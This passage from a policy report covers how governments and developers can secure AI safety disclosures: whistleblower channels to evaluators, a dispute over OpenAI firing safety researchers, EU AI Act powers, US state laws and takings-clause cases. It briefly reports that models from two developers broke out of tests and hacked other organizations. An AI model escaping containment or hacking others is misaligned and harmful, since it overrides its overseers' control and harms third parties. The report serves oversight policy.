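Employees are most likely to know about a missing training run or a test that went badly, because a developer can't easily hide these from the staff who did the work. Giving employees a safe way to tell an evaluator could raise the chance of detection at little cost. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how unsafe such contact can seem.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Korbak as saying "Talking to METR was my job." It also reports Korbak's account that the company gave the reason verbally, not in writing, and that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR.

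The other two, Wang and Balesni, describe different circumstances for their firings. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was access to an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a joint letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that the company had granted this access for recruiting and that its IT staff failed to remove it when Wang asked. The letter adds that Wang opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

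OpenAI rejects this account. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three, and did not connect the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI has not publicly specified the violations, so outsiders can't judge which account is right.

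Korbak and colleagues say OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. They ask the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. Written rules would have protected Korbak if the contact was proper, and made a breach easy to demonstrate if it was not. Without such rules, other employees may decide it is safest to tell evaluators nothing.

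OpenAI's existing protections don't fill this gap. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI promises to protect staff from retaliation when they raise concerns in good faith. OpenAI also says that employees have the right to report to government agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, but that right doesn't cover talking to METR, which is a nonprofit.

The new embedded program also restricts evaluators. NPR reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots," and criticized the lack of access to OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships,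 and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Being able to request conversations helps an evaluator who already knows whom to ask for, but an employee with bad news about a manager's project is unlikely to come forward if OpenAI has to be told before they can discuss it.

A disclosure bargain could require a better channel, through which any employee could contact the named evaluator about safety or the completeness of the developer's disclosures without telling the developer. The evaluator would keep the employee's name private and stay bound by its nondisclosure agreement, so trade secrets would remain protected. It would look for records to confirm the employee's claims before publishing them, because employees can be mistaken or hold grudges. If the developer dismissed someone who had used the channel, it would have to give its reasons in writing to an independent reviewer,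 and it would lose the reward if retaliation were proven.

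## Requiring disclosure by law instead of buying it

Unlike a bargain, a law can require disclosure from developers that would turn down any affordable reward, whose models evaluators most need to see. How much a law can safely require depends on who receives the information. Confidential access preserves a developer's trade secrets, but publication destroys them, and American courts may treat that loss as a taking of property.

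### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act covers developers that offer general-purpose models in Europe, wherever they are based. Each must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and summarize the model's training data, according to a compliance guide from the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

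The Act requires developers to publish only one of these documents, the training-data summary. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported in January 2026 that leading commercial developers had described their data only in broad terms in their early summaries.

The European Commission's AI Office can see much more. It can demand documents and answers. If these don't show whether a developer is complying, or if the office is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model and require access to it, including the source code. Detailed rules took effect on August 10, 2026. They cover how developers must provide access and how the Commission chooses independent experts to help, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can also interview a company's staff and has opened a whistleblower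 tool, Fortune (2026) reports. Officials and their experts must keep trade secrets confidential, so the public might learn little even from a thorough evaluation.

A lawyer told The Next Web that the Commission can fine a developer solely for refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU.

The Act doesn't give private evaluators a right to access models. But developers can sign the Code of Practice to help show that they comply, and signatories agree to have qualified outsiders test a model for systemic risks, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they look for an evaluator and can't find one. They also agree to give some evaluators free access, after release, to the most capable version of the model, its written reasoning and a version with few safeguards. Lawfare's *How Much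 Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign in 2025.

### How the Commission has used its powers

Until August 2, 2026, the AI Office could request access to models but not compel it. It spent months asking Anthropic for access to Mythos. A spokesperson then warned that once the office could enforce the law, the Commission would make sure it got access if needed, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Anthropic agreed in June. The approaching deadline probably helped, though Anthropic may have had other reasons, and OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model without such pressure.

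The Commission began by sending information requests, which had gone to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia by late August (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). In October, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

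OpenAI and Anthropic also faced questions about the summer's incidents, in which their models broke out of tests and hacked other organizations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Under a voluntary arrangement, the office would have had only what the companies chose to send.

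Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission's spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The office's stronger powers are therefore largely untested.

The Act may also have a serious gap. It exempts research, which may include the testing during which both companies' models escaped. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk, but some lawyers think the exemption covers them. In September, MLex (2026) reported that lawmakers were asking whether the Act needed an update to cover models still in testing. If the exemption applies, a developer could avoid scrutiny by keeping its most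 dangerous model in-house.

### What American states require

Congress has not passed a disclosure law for frontier AI, so the main duties come from the states. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarizing their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. New York's RAISE Act has similar rules. Neither law gives outside evaluators a right to examine a model.

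| Law | What the government gets | What the public gets | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documentation, answers and, on demand, access to the model | A summary of the training data | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Incident reports; summaries of risks from models used in-house | A safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | $1 million per violation |
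| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Incident reports within 72 hours | Much the same as under SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| California AB 2013 | Nothing extra | A summary of the training data on 12 topics | Probably $2,500 per violation |

SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. In *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (2025), legal scholar Julius Hattingh examined the bill alongside drafts from New York, Michigan and Illinois, and found no procedure in any of them for contesting a doubtful redaction. Hattingh proposes that developers be barred from withholding trade secrets the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk, and that the state attorney general review redactions. SB 53 as enacted requires developers to justify their redactions and keep the unredacted originals for five years. But a broad exception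 can still defeat a disclosure law, as with the drug data discussed in section 104.

AB 2013 has no exception for trade secrets, but it requires much less detail. CAIDP, which supports the law, argues on its page *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that removing dangerous material from the training data is probably the best safeguard against misuse for weapons, and that outsiders can't tell whether a developer has removed it unless the developer is transparent about the data. That is a good argument for letting evaluators search the data, which AB 2013 doesn't require.

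### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by December 4, 2026, but none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, whereas the voluntary shields some states considered would have reduced liability. Most of the act's measures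 would start after 18 months.

The MONITOR Act would create a routine wait before release, which the government needs in order to offer faster release as a reward. The SAFE AI Act would do more for access itself, because the government rather than the developer would decide who got it.

### A pesticide law with exclusivity, payment and publication

The Takings Clause of the US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the leading case on whether the clause protects trade secrets, concerned a disclosure bargain.

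A company that wants to sell a pesticide in the United States must register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit studies of its effects on health and the environment. Monsanto said its studies had cost more than $23.6 million. In 1978, Congress amended the pesticide statute to bar the EPA for ten years from using a company's data on a new active ingredient to register a rival's product without the company's permission. Once the ten years were over, or from the start for other data, a rival could rely on a study by offering to pay the company that had submitted it. This rule applied until 15 years after the study was submitted. If the two companies couldn't agree on a price, an arbitrator set it.

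The amendments also opened the health, safety and environmental data on registered pesticides to the public, so independent scientists could check a company's studies while its exclusivity lasted. The EPA generally had to keep manufacturing methods secret, and it could not knowingly give the data to foreign or multinational pesticide makers. The pesticide law shows that exclusivity and publication can run at the same time, although drug companies had persuaded Congress that their own data should stay secret until generic competition was possible.

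Monsanto sued, arguing that the EPA took its property both by publishing its data and by using it to approve rivals' products. In 1984, the Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause. Whether the government had taken them depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted them.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said about secrecy | Was release or reuse a taking? |
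|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | It made no promise | No |
| October 22, 1972, to September 30, 1978 | The EPA would protect data marked as trade secrets | It could be |
| From October 1, 1978 | The EPA could release and reuse data on the new terms | No |

Monsanto reasonably expected the government to keep its promise when it decided to invest in studies and submit them, so Congress could not withdraw that promise without compensating the company. From October 1978, Monsanto knew the terms in advance and could decide whether registration was worth accepting them.

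Even for the middle period, the Court left the statute in force, so Monsanto could seek compensation but could not keep the studies from the public. It had to use the arbitration process first, and could then seek any remaining compensation from the government.

The ruling is encouraging for a law that requires confidential access to AI models, because an evaluator who tests a model on the developer's servers doesn't publish the developer's secrets or use them to approve a rival's product. But publishing the findings later may be expensive for a regulator that has promised secrecy. The White House's order on voluntary testing, which provides for protecting confidential information, might lead developers to expect secrecy.

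### The tobacco case

In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to report each brand's ingredients to the state, which could publish them if doing so might reduce risks to public health. The court protected the companies' trade secrets even though the state had not promised to keep them confidential.

Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that the two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought publication would destroy the property completely, because a trade secret no longer exists once everyone knows it. The other thought the rule about total loss applied only to land, and instead weighed the economic loss, the companies' expectations and the character of the state's action. That test also favored the companies, whose expectation of secrecy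 came from a long American tradition of letting them keep their recipes private.

Massachusetts had also provided no way for the companies to claim compensation, so the court invalidated the whole statute. Musser recommends that AI laws include an arbitration process like the one in *Monsanto*, which would make a court less likely to block the entire law. However, the public might have to pay the compensation. A government that published a valuable training method could owe far more than one that published a list of failed safety tests.

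Hattingh worries that AI laws are creating the same kind of tradition. If states let developers redact every trade secret now, a court may later decide that the developers reasonably expected this to continue. A legislature could reduce the risk by stating from the start that some safety information may become public.

### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

xAI sued California on December 29, 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It argued that the law took its trade secrets, compelled it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and was too vague to follow. The next day it posted a short summary of its training data. It said the summary revealed no trade secrets, but told the court that full compliance would reveal them.

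On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. xAI had not identified a particular secret it would have to reveal. According to PPC Land (2026), xAI acknowledged in its complaint that many AI companies' datasets overlap, and didn't allege that its own were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) observes that it would be highly unusual for so little detail about a company to count as a trade secret.

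The free-speech claim came closer to succeeding. The judge thought AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, because the law helps customers compare products, so California has to satisfy a moderately demanding test. xAI showed a "distinct possibility" of winning on this point, but it needed to show it was likely to win.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard arguments on November 18. One judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. For now, developers still have to comply. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law temporarily, and the lower court has paused the rest of the case until it is over.

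A broad ruling on free speech could affect more than training data. xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, which would require California to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely tailored to it. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports concern that such a ruling could threaten SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law. A lawyer who filed a brief supporting California told Transformer that the state would probably win. In another case in November, the same court let California require companies to report their direct greenhouse gas emissions and those from purchased energy, but temporarily blocked its rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. The court may also distinguish narrow disclosure duties from broad ones in xAI's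 case.

Confidential access seems safer than publication on this point too. Judge Bernal treated AB 2013 as a rule that makes companies speak directly to the public, and distinguished it from a duty to report to the government. Letting an evaluator run tests on a model requires even less speech from the developer.

### Whether a benefit makes disclosure voluntary

*Monsanto* suggests that the government can reduce the risk of a takings claim by offering developers a valuable benefit in exchange for disclosing their secrets on terms they know in advance. Hattingh suggests registration or a safe harbor as the benefit, and Musser adds that the government should avoid promising secrecy.

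The objection is that under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government can't always make people give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit. Some scholars think *Monsanto* defeats any takings claim if the law never promised secrecy, but others think the doctrine prevents a government from demanding trade secrets as a condition of a license.

The Supreme Court strengthened the objection in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). A federal program required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, and the government argued that they had accepted this by choosing to sell raisins. The Court disagreed, saying that permission to sell a dangerous pesticide is a special benefit, but that selling raisins is not a benefit the government can make conditional on giving up part of the crop.

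A law that makes disclosure a condition of selling AI models therefore carries some risk, because a court would have to decide whether selling a frontier model is more like selling pesticides or selling raisins. California's version of the argument is weaker still for models that were already on sale when AB 2013 passed, since their developers can't retroactively choose to stay out of the state. A developer has no existing right to extra exclusivity, a liability shield or a government contract, so requiring disclosure in exchange for any of these would be much easier to defend. This is the strongest legal argument for a bargain when the government wants to publish trade secrets.

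### Comparing a requirement with a reward

A legal requirement will get unwilling developers to disclose only if refusing costs them more than complying. In the earlier example, disclosure cost a developer $40 million plus $1 billion times the chance of a bad finding. The largest EU fine for a developer with yearly sales of $6 billion is about $180 million, so a developer that cared only about money would rather pay it than disclose once its chance of a bad finding rose above 14%. The reward worth $300 million would persuade it to disclose as long as that chance was below 26%.

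Keeping a model off the market is a stronger threat. Suppose Europe supplies a quarter of the model's $500 million in monthly revenue. A three-month ban would cost the developer $375 million on top of the fine, so complying would pay for any developer with a chance below about 51%. This assumes the Commission is certain to act, but political pressure could make it hesitate. After the EU fined Google $1 billion under a different law in July, President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs.

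Requiring disclosure costs the public less than buying it. According to Agence Europe, the AI Office had about 140 staff before it began enforcing the rules, 40 of them working on AI safety. The EU has since been adding 38 more. Their salaries cost far less than exclusivity for a best-selling product, and under a requirement customers don't pay higher prices in return for a developer's cooperation. Drug law also supports this approach, since the requirement to test drugs in children led to about three times as many label changes as the exclusivity reward.

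A small bargain can start sooner than a legal requirement. An agency can put disclosure terms in its next contract, and OpenAI's outside evaluators were due to start work within weeks of the company's announcement. The EU, by contrast, adopted the AI Act in 2024 but could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. A bargain that depends on new exclusivity or a liability shield might be just as slow, because it would also need legislation.

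Developers can also respond to a requirement by moving their headquarters or withholding products. Moving wouldn't exempt them from the AI Act, which applies to anyone who offers a model in the EU. Withholding products is more plausible. In 2024, Meta withheld an image-processing version of its Llama model from Europe, blaming unpredictable regulation. A large market such as the United States or the EU can probably withstand this better than a small state can. Still, a model released elsewhere or used only in-house can create risks for people who can't use it. A rule based on the computing power used in training would cover in-house models that a rule based on sales might miss.

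Musser suggests relying less on disclosure and instead setting performance standards that developers can meet without revealing how. This could protect training methods, but someone would still have to test whether a model meets them. Testing for dangerous abilities means giving an evaluator access to a version without safeguards.

### Requiring access and paying for more

The two approaches can be combined. The law could require every frontier developer to give an assigned evaluator confidential access to its models, including those it uses only in-house. The minimum required access might include a version of each model without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning, internal test reports, and enough documents and interviews for a moderate-assurance audit (AAL-2). Developers would also have to run specified tests, because a duty to disclose results can otherwise discourage testing. A reward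 could then pay for more than this minimum, such as white-box research or publishing full test reports that the evaluator has checked.

Requiring evaluation by law would solve much of the problem of developers with bad results staying out. In a purely voluntary bargain, the reward has to cover what a bad finding would cost, so a developer certain of one would need more than $1.04 billion. If the law already requires evaluation, the developer faces that cost anyway, and the reward has to cover only the extra disclosure. Suppose white-box research costs the developer another $10 million in staff and computing, adds one percentage point to the chance of a $3 billion leak, and adds five points to the chance of a finding that costs $1 billion. A reward of just over $90 million would then be enough. A developer whose problems were likely to show up only in the deeper tests would need a larger reward.

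The combination also fits the constitutional cases. The law would require developers to disclose their secrets only in confidence, which is easier to defend than requiring publication. Developers could then choose whether to publish them in exchange for a benefit they had no right to. The statute should still specify in advance which safety findings may become public without the developer's consent, so that no developer can later claim it was promised secrecy.

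Lawmakers would have to keep basic access a requirement rather than let it become something developers are rewarded for. Developers would prefer to be rewarded for everything they disclose, and a government that wants their cooperation quickly may be tempted to agree. Europe's rule for children's medicines is a useful model, since a study plan is mandatory and only completing the studies earns the six-month extension.
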